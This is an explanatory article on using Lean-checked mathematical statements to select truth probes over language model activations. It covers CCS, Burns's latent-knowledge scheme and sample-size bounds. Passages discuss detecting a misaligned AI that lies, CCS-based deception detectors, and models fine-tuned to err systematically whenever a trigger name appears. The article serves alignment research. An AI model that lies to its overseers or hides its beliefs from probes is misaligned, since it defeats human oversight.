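# Proof-assistant-checked mathematical statements as labels for truth probes

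## What are truth probes and proof assistants?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement in a text is true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks mathematical proofs. People or programs write the statements and their proofs in a formal language. Truth probes belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and date from the early 2020s. Proof assistants are decades older and come from logic and computer science.

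Researchers train and test truth probes on statements whose truth they already know, normally from people or from reference data that people compiled. In mathematics, a proof assistant can supply some of these truth labels without any person judging the claim. This matters when researchers want a probe for "true" but their data fit a probe for "a human would say true" equally well. No published study appears to have selected truth probes with such labels, so most of what is known about combining the two comes from separate work on truth probes and proof assistants.

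### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. When this model reads "37 + 15 = 52.", the final full stop alone has 32 lists of 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the activations from that last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole statement.

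To train a linear probe, a researcher runs many statements with known truth values through the model, picks a layer and stores the activations $h_i$ of each statement with its label $y_i$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Subtracting the average over all statements gives centred activations $\tilde h_i$. The probe is then

$$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

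$w$ is a list of 4,096 weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get a score, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts the weights until true statements tend to get high probabilities and false ones low. The language model does not change. $w$ can also be pictured as a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, with true statements lying further along it than false ones, which is why researchers call it a "truth direction".

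*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used a simpler method, computing $w$ by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes of this kind classified statements about as well as logistic regression. They did better than logistic regression in a second test, which altered the activations along the probe's direction while the model was running and checked whether the model then treated false statements as true.

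*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio first introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and that Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether statements are true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe by Bürger and colleagues that classified unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing.

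High accuracy on statements that resemble the training data does not show that a probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Between layers 4 and 10, the probes classified new sentences of the same form almost perfectly but got almost all negated ones wrong, labelling true negations false and false ones true. In the middle layers, this problem went away. A plausible explanation, which Marks and Tegmark discuss, is that a probe can detect something like close association instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the sentence affirms or denies the connection, so association goes with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

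In another example, from simple mathematics, Marks and Tegmark built one set of statements of the form "x is larger than y" and another of the form "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked their results and reports that probes trained on the first set and tested on the second reached an accuracy of only 0.07 on a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 on one with 70 billion. The first figure is far below chance, so the probe had found a feature that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". Probes trained on both sets and tested on the meanings of Spanish words reached 0.97 on both models, while a classifier given only the wording got 0.49. The labels were correct in both cases, but only the combined training set included statements that separated truth from the feature correlated with it. Several directions can fit the same labelled data, and choosing among them requires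 labelled statements on which their predictions differ.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They reasoned that a model trained on human text or human ratings can learn to reproduce people's mistakes, and that human labels may become less reliable as the questions get harder. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies instead on the fact that either a clear-cut statement or its negation must be true, but not both.

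The input is a set of yes-no questions without answers. From each question the method makes a contrast pair, for example "Is 91 a prime number? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Is 91 a prime number? No" ($x^-$), and records the model's activations for both. The two texts differ in their last word and also in their truth (91 is 7 × 13, so the second is true). To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns the probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ to the two members of each pair, and training looks for the weights that minimise

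$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2\Big]$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text meets this condition but is useless. The second term rules out this solution by penalizing low confidence. It is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) and 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1).

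The loss for (0.1, 0.9) is also 0.01. In any consistent probe, the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so replacing every probability $p$ by $1 - p$ swaps $p^+$ and $p^-$ and leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not determine the sign of the result, and training can return a probe that gives high scores to true statements or one that gives high scores to false statements.

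Burns and colleagues handled this by computing the accuracy both ways and reporting the higher figure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does the same. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) trains CCS without labels, then uses labels only to decide whether to flip the score. In principle, conjunctions can fix the sign without labels, provided the model handles them properly. If the probe puts two statements into opposite groups, one of them is false, so the sentence joining them with "and" is also false, and the group the probe puts it in must be the false one.

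Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were correct 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution that the model may not have been imitating the errors, because prefixes with correct answers had similar effects.

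The harder problem with CCS is that consistency is a weak test of truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that any feature with two values should be consistent in the same way. "A human would say this is true" usually changes between a statement and its negation just as truth does, so a probe for it can have an equally low loss. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% in nearly every run. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% at the answer token, with a standard deviation of 14 points. They attribute the instability to datasets whose contrast pairs don't isolate a single feature. They also found that the confidence term, which blocks the 0.5 solution, pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations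 vary most, and truth may not be one of these.

A few trusted labels would be enough to determine which direction of a CCS probe corresponds to "true". To distinguish truth from another feature that is just as consistent, we need labels for statements on which the two differ. For mathematics, a proof assistant could provide these labels.

### What a proof assistant checks

The following theorem is written in Lean, the proof assistant that most work on AI and mathematics currently uses. It formalizes the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even.

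```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary natural numbers, `m` and `n`. The second line contains the hypotheses. `hm` states that `m = 2 * a` for some number `a`, which means that `m` is even, and `hn` states the same for `n`. The third line, up to `:=`, is the conclusion that `m + n = 2 * c` for some `c`. Everything before `:=` is the formal statement.

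The proof starts at `by`. The first step extracts the number `a` and the fact `ha` that `m = 2 * a` from the hypothesis `hm`, and the second does the same for `n`, giving the number `b`. The last line gives `a + b` as the number `c` and uses `omega`, a built-in procedure for this sort of arithmetic, to prove the remaining equation, `m + n = 2 * (a + b)`. Commands such as `obtain`, `exact` and `omega` are called tactics.

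*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) explains that Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type. Tactics only assemble this term in the background. In this example, the term amounts to a function that takes `m`, `n` and evidence for the two hypotheses, and returns a number `c` with evidence that `m + n = 2 * c`. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, makes the final check. It works out the term's type from the rules of the logic and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement.

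A mistake in `omega` could produce a faulty term, but the kernel would reject it. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. *What is the kernel?* connects this design to the "de Bruijn criterion", under which a proof assistant may search for proofs by any means, provided that it ends with a proof a small checker can verify. Anyone who wants labels can therefore use a proof that a language model wrote after thousands of failed attempts, without having to trust the model or understand the proof.

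If a proof assistant rejects a proof, however, the statement may still be true. Labeling it false requires a disproof, which is a checked proof of its negation. If the conclusion above ended in `4 * c`, the theorem would be false, and one could disprove it using the numbers 2 and 4.

A user can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean's manual warns that axioms make it possible to prove false propositions, and that a proof is only as trustworthy as the axioms it uses. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, has a similar effect, so anyone collecting labels should have Lean list the axioms each theorem depends on. Users must still trust other parts of the system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions the operating system, the hardware and, unless the user exports the proof to a separate checker, the parts of Lean that turn what the user typed into terms.

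Checkers can also have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (Lean, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any theorem. Ramana Kumar exploited it in an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean released a fix on 28 July 2026, three days after he published it. Independent checkers give some protection, since two programs are less likely to share a mistake. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original.

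### Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

Lean and Rocq (until recently called Coq) use closely related logics, both versions of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions. Types in these logics can depend on values, so that "a list of length n" is a type. Isabelle is a framework for several logics, but most mathematics in it uses higher-order logic, which has simpler types and is well suited to automatic proof search. Isabelle's kernel also differs in that it normally keeps no complete proof term and instead allows only its own inference rules to create theorems. Rocq's basic logic does not include the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement or its negation holds, although users can add it as an axiom. Isabelle's higher-order logic includes it from the start, and Lean's library, Mathlib, uses it freely. Mathlib is a single, unified collection containing hundreds of thousands of theorems,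 according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Isabelle has the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection of separate contributions, and Rocq's mathematics is spread over several libraries, of which Mathematical Components is among the best known. For labelling, the library probably matters more than the logic, because a claim may take only one line to state if the library already defines the object it concerns, but otherwise somebody has to write the definitions first.

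### From informal claims to formal statements

Writing the formal statement can be laborious even for experts. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a recent result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which a team of mathematicians took a month to put just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean. Anyone who wants labels for thousands of informal claims will therefore look to autoformalization, the machine translation of informal claims into formal statements. Jana and colleagues also use the term for translating whole proofs. In practice, people still do part of this work. When AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, humans had translated the problems for it.

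The kernel does not check the translation, because it receives only the formal statement and the proof term, not the informal claim. If someone translating the claim about even numbers had typed `1 * c` in the conclusion instead of `2 * c`, the statement would be that `m + n` equals some number. This is true and easy to prove, so the kernel would accept the proof even though the theorem is no longer about evenness. Lean has a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the formal statement in a safe environment, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Lean's guidance recommends it for high-risk uses such as prize competitions and unaligned AI. But comparator also starts from a formal statement, so it cannot detect a bad translation.

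This gap is hard to avoid for truth probes. The language model usually receives the claim in ordinary prose, and the probe works on the resulting activations, whereas the proof assistant checks a Lean statement that the model may never have processed. Using the proof assistant's verdict to label the prose assumes that the prose and the Lean statement mean the same thing.

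## How can checked statements help choose the right probe?

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) can return several probes that meet its criterion about equally well, and the labels people can supply may not distinguish them. Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, argued in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), that the list of candidates would be short. Choosing one probe from a short list takes little information, and a proof assistant might provide it.

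### Burns's argument from a few bits

In the post, Burns considers a future model, "GPT-n", that has learned things no human knows. Since its developers train it to predict human text, its activations should represent what a human would say about a statement. Burns expects them to also represent whether the statement is true, because that would help the model predict what well-informed writers say. Representing whether Bill Gates would agree with the statement, for example, would rarely help. Burns therefore conjectures that the model will consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features.

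A search could then list the truth-like features by finding one, looking for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the model's own belief is on the list, we still have to identify it. One bit of information can distinguish two candidates, three bits can distinguish eight, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. Burns usually imagines that one to three bits will still be needed, and thinks that even ten would make little difference.

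Burns hoped to get these bits without labels. One idea, which he credits to Beth Barnes, is to use questions too hard for any human. On these, "what a human would say" should be close to 50/50, while the model's belief should be confident. Another candidate is "what a misaligned AI system would say". If we had both this feature and the model's belief but did not know which was which, we would still know that the misaligned system lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns conjectures that lying takes deliberate effort, so the lies should be easier to predict from the misaligned system's representations than from the model's own.

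These are proposals, not results, and one commenter pointed out a weakness in the first. People can be confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information. For example, $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39, so someone who tries the first dozen cases may well believe the claim that it is prime for every natural number. At $n = 40$ it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Both features might give confident answers about this claim, so comparing their confidence would not help, but a checked disproof would, because it shows that the claim is false.

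### Is the list really short?

*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* argues that truth-like information includes many belief systems besides the model's own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who had tried to build a deception detector with CCS, have a similar concern. They expect very capable models to simulate many other agents and to represent what those agents know in much the same way as what the model itself knows. A simulated agent need not be human, and might be almost identical to the model but wrong only on the point in question. Some features might also appear only with a particular prompt, so a search using one prompt could miss them.

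Farquhar and colleagues also proved that consistency alone does not limit the list. For every way of sorting statements into two classes, there is a probe with zero CCS loss that sorts them that way. The proof does not guarantee that this probe is linear, but their experiments show that linear probes can also track something other than truth. When they added "banana" to half of the contrast pairs and "shed" to the other half, CCS often produced a probe that detected which word was present.

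The evidence about simulated agents is weaker. Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset to test whether CCS would find the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, and mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still think the hypothesis is probably right, but describe their reasons as conceptual.

Another commenter on Burns's post gave a construction in which the list is enormous. Suppose a model stores $d$ facts in $d$ dimensions. It represents fact $i$ by a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and the fact's negation by the same vector with −1 in place of 1. Any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1 then gives every fact a score of 1 or −1 and its negation the opposite score, so it is perfectly consistent. There are $2^d$ such directions. The commenter thought this encoding unlikely, but found it plausible that a model stores groups of facts, such as those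 that one political party accepts and another rejects. A hundred groups that can be combined freely would give $2^{100}$ truth-like directions, and choosing among them would take 100 bits instead of ten.

Nobody has counted the truth-like features of a large model. Burns suspected that 2022 models had only one, roughly "what a human would say is true". Labels can't help find a separate feature for truth if the model doesn't have one.

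### Should labels train the probe or validate it?

A third commenter questioned doing without labels, arguing that a method would be strictly more likely to work if it also used whatever labels were available. But the commenter said that if a probe performed well only with the help of labels, we should suspect overfitting, meaning that it had adapted to the particular examples and would fail on others. The commenter was not sure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or the reverse. Burns basically agreed that consistency was valuable as a check on a method, but he did not see what validating with it would involve. He thought we would learn little more from finding that a probe trained on labels was consistent wherever we could check.

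EleutherAI, a research group, developed a method called VINC-S that adds labels to the consistency conditions during training. The group also notes that CCS varies so much between runs that finding a good probe may take many trials, and someone has to decide which trial was good. Labels already help to select probes, even in work on methods that train without them. In a 2026 comparison of such methods, Anthropic took activations from the layer where CCS performed best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measuring that performance requires correct answers.

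Wen, Ankner and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their label-free method is competitive with training on human labels, both on GSM8K and on a set of common misconceptions. But people can work out the answers to school problems like those in GSM8K, so a high score on them does not show whether the method would follow the truth or human opinion where the two differ.

When labels are scarce, there is a mathematical reason to use them to select a probe rather than train one. With only 40 labelled statements, training can almost always adjust a probe's 4,096 weights to reproduce all 40 labels, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is almost no evidence that the probe detects truth. If we instead choose from 1,024 probes that we made without looking at the labels, it is very unlikely that any of them will match 40 random labels, so a good score is much stronger evidence.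 However, selection can only return a probe we already have.

### The selection procedure

With a proof assistant as the source of labels, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Fix the list of candidates. These might be CCS probes from different layers and random starting points. Since CCS does not determine which end of a direction means "true", each direction goes on the list twice, once with its scores reversed.
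2. Collect mathematical statements that played no part in making the candidates. Each needs a text for the language model and a formal statement for the proof assistant.
3. Run a prover, a program that searches for proofs, on each formal statement and separately on its negation, with a fixed limit on computing time. If the proof assistant accepts a proof of the statement, label it true. If it accepts a proof of the negation, label it false. If the prover finds neither, the statement gets no label. Accepted proofs of both would mean a contradictory axiom or a bug, and one would have to find the cause before using any of the labels.
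4. Run each text through the language model and record every candidate's answer.
5. Count how many labelled statements each candidate gets right, and keep the candidate with the highest count.
6. Measure the accuracy of the winner on new labelled statements. Its score in step 5 will tend to be too high, because the best of many candidates has usually been lucky as well as good.

Listing each direction twice, once with each sign, also keeps the comparison fair. Burns and colleagues reported CCS's score for the better of the two signs, so it could never fall below chance, while the scores of competing methods could, as a reviewer pointed out under Burns's post.

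### Why only disagreements count

Suppose that candidate A follows the truth fairly well and candidate B follows the opinion of a hasty human. Their answers to six statements might look like this (the answers are invented):

| Statement | Label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of two even numbers is even. | true | true | true |
| 91 is a prime number. | false | false | true |
| $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every natural number $n$. | false | false | true |
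| 0.999… equals 1. | true | true | false |
| Every continuous function on the real line has a derivative at some point. | false | true | true |
| Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. | none | true | true |

Probe A gets four of the five labelled statements right and probe B gets one. The difference comes from the three statements about 91, $n^2 + n + 41$ and 0.999…, which make up the disagreement set of A and B. Both probes are right about even numbers and wrong about continuous functions. Adding a million statements like "the sum of two even numbers is even" would raise both accuracies to nearly 100% and leave the gap at three statements. The last statement is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, so it has no label and would not help even if A and B disagreed about it.

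Some rival probes are easy to eliminate. A probe that detects the word "banana" misclassifies about half of all statements, provided the word appears equally often in true and false ones. Rivals that are usually right are harder to eliminate. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* describes an experiment in which about half of the probes learned the view of a character called Alice. Alice is wrong only about companies, so telling these probes from the others requires labelled questions about companies.

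In that experiment the researchers knew where to look because they had invented Alice. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used the same idea on a larger scale. They built 12 datasets and fine-tuned models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance on which statements a probe for truth and its rivals will give different answers. But the candidate probes' answers take little compute and require no labels, so one can first find the statements on which the probes disagree, then run the prover on those. This does not bias the comparison, because the choice of statements depends only on the probes' answers and not on which answers are right.

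Even on the disagreement set, these labels may not separate truth from "what a human who ran the checker would conclude", because that feature matches every label the checker produces.

### How many labelled statements are enough?

We can calculate how large the disagreement sets need to be. Suppose there are $k$ candidates, and call the one we want the true candidate. For each of its $k - 1$ rivals, there is a disagreement set of $n$ labelled statements. Assume that all labels are correct and that the true candidate is right on each statement with probability $p > 1/2$.

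Every answer is either "true" or "false", so whenever the two candidates disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the true candidate gets $S$ of the $n$ statements right, the rival gets $n - S$. The true candidate therefore wins if $S > n/2$. The average of $S$ is $pn$, so the true candidate fails to win only if $S/n$ is below its average by at least $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such bad luck. For $n$ independent right-or-wrong answers, it states that the share of right answers falls short of its average by $t$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $t = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives

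$$P\left(S \le \tfrac{n}{2}\right) \le e^{-2n(p - 1/2)^2} = e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2}$$

This is the risk from one rival. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the risk from all $k - 1$ rivals together is at most $k - 1$ times as large. We want it to be no greater than some allowed failure probability $d$:

$$(k-1)\,e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2} \le d$$

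Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2\,\ln\big((k-1)/d\big)}{(2p-1)^2}$$

With Burns's upper figure of $k = 1{,}024$ candidates, a failure probability of $d = 0.01$ and an accuracy of $p = 0.9$, the numerator is $2 \ln(102{,}300) \approx 23.07$ and the denominator is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The result is 36.05, so 37 statements in each disagreement set are enough. The next table gives the same calculation for other values, again with $d = 0.01$.

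| Candidates | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 bit) | 15 | 58 | 231 |
| 8 (3 bits) | 21 | 82 | 328 |
| 1,024 (10 bits) | 37 | 145 | 577 |
| $2^{100}$ (100 bits) | 231 | 924 | 3,696 |

The number of candidates, $k$, has little effect on how many statements are needed, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Probes from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 random starting points per layer and both signs, would make 1,920 candidates and raise the requirement from 37 to 39 statements per disagreement set. Even $2^{100}$ candidates would need only a few hundred statements per disagreement set at $p = 0.9$. But that is too many candidates to score one by one, so one would have to use the labels to search among them, which is a form of training.

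Accuracy matters much more. When $p$ drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the requirement becomes about sixteen times as large. The relevant accuracy is that on the disagreement set, which may be well below the accuracy on mathematics in general. Statements that mislead people are often hard, and a model that learned from human text may make the same mistakes. If the model's belief is wrong on most of the statements where it differs from human opinion, $p$ is below one half and the procedure will tend to choose human opinion. The labels favour the most accurate candidate, which may not be the model's belief.

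Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of statements needed. An exact binomial calculation under the same assumptions gives 19 statements instead of 37 for 1,024 candidates, and 5 instead of 15 for two. These numbers are for each disagreement set, though, not the whole collection. If the true candidate and its closest rival differ on 2% of the labelled statements, it takes about 1,850 labelled statements to get 37 on which they differ.

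The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that whether the true candidate is right about one statement does not affect its chances on the others. This assumption can easily fail. For example, 37 statements of the form "$x$ is larger than $y$" are easy to write, but a probe that handles "larger" incorrectly might get them all wrong, so they could provide little more evidence than one statement. It would be safer to draw the statements from many areas of mathematics and word them in different ways, or to count each family of similar statements as one.

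Finally, the formula assumes that the true candidate is on the list. Farquhar and colleagues consider this unproven for CCS and want an objective way to tell whether a search has recovered the model's own knowledge. If it has not, the procedure still selects a candidate. A poor score on new statements would be a reason to doubt that candidate, but a good score could also come from a feature that happens to match the truth on the kind of mathematics in the test.

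### Which text should the model read?

So far, "statement" has meant both what the language model reads and what the proof assistant checks. In practice, there are three ways to pair the two, each with different weaknesses.

The model can read the formal statement itself. For the claim about primes, this would be

```lean
∀ n : Nat, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)
```

where `∀` means "for every". The label then belongs to exactly the text that produced the activations, and no translation can go wrong. Such statements are also easy to generate in large numbers. But the purpose is usually to find a probe that works on ordinary language, and a direction that separates true from false Lean code may not do so for prose. Negation and the switch from "larger" to "smaller" have already defeated probes within plain English, and the step from Lean to English is bigger. Burns raises a related worry, that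 a model may have knowledge that it does not connect to sentences in natural language.

Alternatively, the model can read the informal claim while a person writes the formal statement. This tests the probe on the kind of text that matters. It requires human judgement again, but only on whether the two texts mean the same thing, which a competent person can often decide without knowing whether the claim is true. The drawback is the work of writing the formal statements. A small team could write a few dozen per disagreement set if the library already has the definitions, but several thousand would be a major project.

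The third option is to let a program translate the informal claim. This makes it practical to produce thousands of labels, but some will be wrong for the informal claims they are attached to. If the program wrote `∃` ("there is") in place of `∀` ("for all"), Lean would accept a proof, since $n = 0$ gives the prime 41, and the false informal claim would be labelled "true". A hasty human would also call the claim true. On this statement, the wrong label would therefore favour a probe for "a human would say true" over the probe we want.

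A researcher could combine the pairings by using formal text to cut a long list of candidate probes to a short one, then choosing among the remaining probes with a few dozen informal claims that people have formalized. The first round might drop a probe that works well on prose but badly on Lean code. Keeping every candidate that does clearly better than chance on the formal text, and not just the best few, would reduce this risk, though $k$ would be slightly larger in the second round.

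## Do language models carry a readable signal for mathematical truth?

The selection procedure needs a language model whose activations let a simple probe separate true mathematical statements from false ones. Experiments have found such signals for comparisons of two numbers, three-digit sums and short logical deductions, mostly in small open models. Nobody appears to have tested theorems that need a long proof. Some of the newest work suggests that these probes mainly track the answer the model would give.

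### Comparisons of numbers

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark built two sets of 1,980 statements each, "larger" and "smaller", with statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They ran the statements through three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7-billion model, the statements grouped by wording, for example by whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger" pointed the opposite way from the direction for "smaller". In the 70-billion model, one direction separated true from false in both sets. In the 13- and 70-billion models, probes trained on both sets generalized to the statements about Spanish words with all three training methods that Marks and Tegmark tried.

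A language model learns to predict likely text, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones, so a truth probe might only detect likelihood. Negated sentences help separate the two. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still "France", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that states no facts, labelled by whether its last token was the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, and worse than chance where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated. The models' activations therefore carry information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

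The experiments in which Marks and Tegmark altered activations along a probe's direction are harder to interpret. They scored the effect on false statements about Spanish words, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called the statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a direction learned only from number comparisons scored 0.66, and 1.03 in reverse, when used to make true statements look false. These scores are striking because number comparisons have nothing to do with Spanish. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.68 (0.27 in reverse), and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well. A large effect on the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

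*The Geometry of Truth* uses simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledges that it cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". Lean could check all 3,960 of its number comparisons in moments, but people would give the same labels, so this dataset would not help tell the two features apart.

### Correct sums behind wrong answers

Sums that a model gets wrong are more informative, because the correct answer differs from the model's output. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Google's small Gemma 2 2B model prompts such as "327+471=" and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They collected 800 sums, balanced so that the model got about half right, and used 70% to train probes to predict the first digit of the correct answer, where the model made most of its errors.

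In the last layers, the better probes recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe that only read off the model's forthcoming answer would have been right about 50% of the time. Success depended heavily on the kind of probe. Logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit worked, as did a probe that read the digit as an angle on a circle, but a probe that treated the digit as a position along a line failed in every layer. When the sums were steps in GSM8K word problems, the best probes still recovered the correct digit 80 to 90% of the time.

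The probe might have extracted the two numbers from the activations and added them itself, in which case the model need not represent the result at all. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on layer 5 of 26. These recovered the individual digits of the two numbers with accuracies between 88% and 100%, yet probes at that depth could not predict the sum. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the sum at layer 5, where both numbers were already available. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

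This conclusion seems reasonable, but the test does not fully rule out the alternative. It shows that a probe trained on 560 sums cannot learn to add from the activations in layer 5. Later layers may represent the numbers, or intermediate results, in a form that makes adding easier, so a probe there could still do part of the addition itself.

This probe also differs from a truth probe because it predicts a digit, not whether a claim is true. One could compare that digit with the first digit of a stated sum, but "327 + 471 = 799" would pass because the correct answer, 798, also starts with 7. The study covers only addition and some subtraction.

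### Judging answers to school problems

GSM8K-verification, a task in the unsupervised elicitation work by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, is closer to judging claims. Llama 3 8B has to decide whether a proposed answer to a GSM8K problem is correct. The method searches for labels that the model finds mutually predictable, which means that they make this sum large:

$$\sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other examples with their labels}\big)$$

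Here $x_i$ is a problem with a proposed answer, $y_i$ is the label "correct" or "incorrect", and $P$ is the probability the model gives to that label after reading the other labelled examples. The search also enforces the rule that two different answers to one problem cannot both be correct. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. This matched fine-tuning on the dataset's own labels and beat fine-tuning on labels from crowdworkers.

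The search used no outside labels, so the pretrained model must already have distinguished right from wrong answers quite well. However, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the experiment does not show that a linear probe could read the distinction from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The method also fails for concepts that are not salient to the model. For example, Wen and colleagues note that it cannot discover someone's private taste for poems about the sun. It is an open question whether the truth of a difficult theorem is salient to a model.

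### Does a probe add anything to the model's own answer?

A probe is needed to find out what a model has worked out only if it is more accurate than the model's own answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied this with logical deductions in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Each of the 1,200 test items gave a model premises and a conclusion, and the model answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. In half of the items, one small edit had made the conclusion invalid. The smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time.

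The model's activations nevertheless distinguished valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes tested on forms of argument missing from their training data reached 0.964. But most of this signal was also present in the model's output scores. Before choosing a word, the model computes one score for YES and another for NO, and the difference between them reached an AUC of 0.887 without a probe. The difference was always positive, so the model always said YES, but it was generally smaller for invalid conclusions. Raising the cut-off for YES from zero to a larger difference increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

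| Task | Model | Model's own answers | Output scores (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions | Qwen3-0.6B | always YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Deductions | Qwen3-4B | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Deductions | Qwen3-8B | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | Qwen3-0.6B | always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | Qwen3-0.6B | always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The 8-billion-parameter model looks worse than the 4-billion one mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. On deductions, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrinks from 0.076 in the smallest model to less than 0.01 in the largest.

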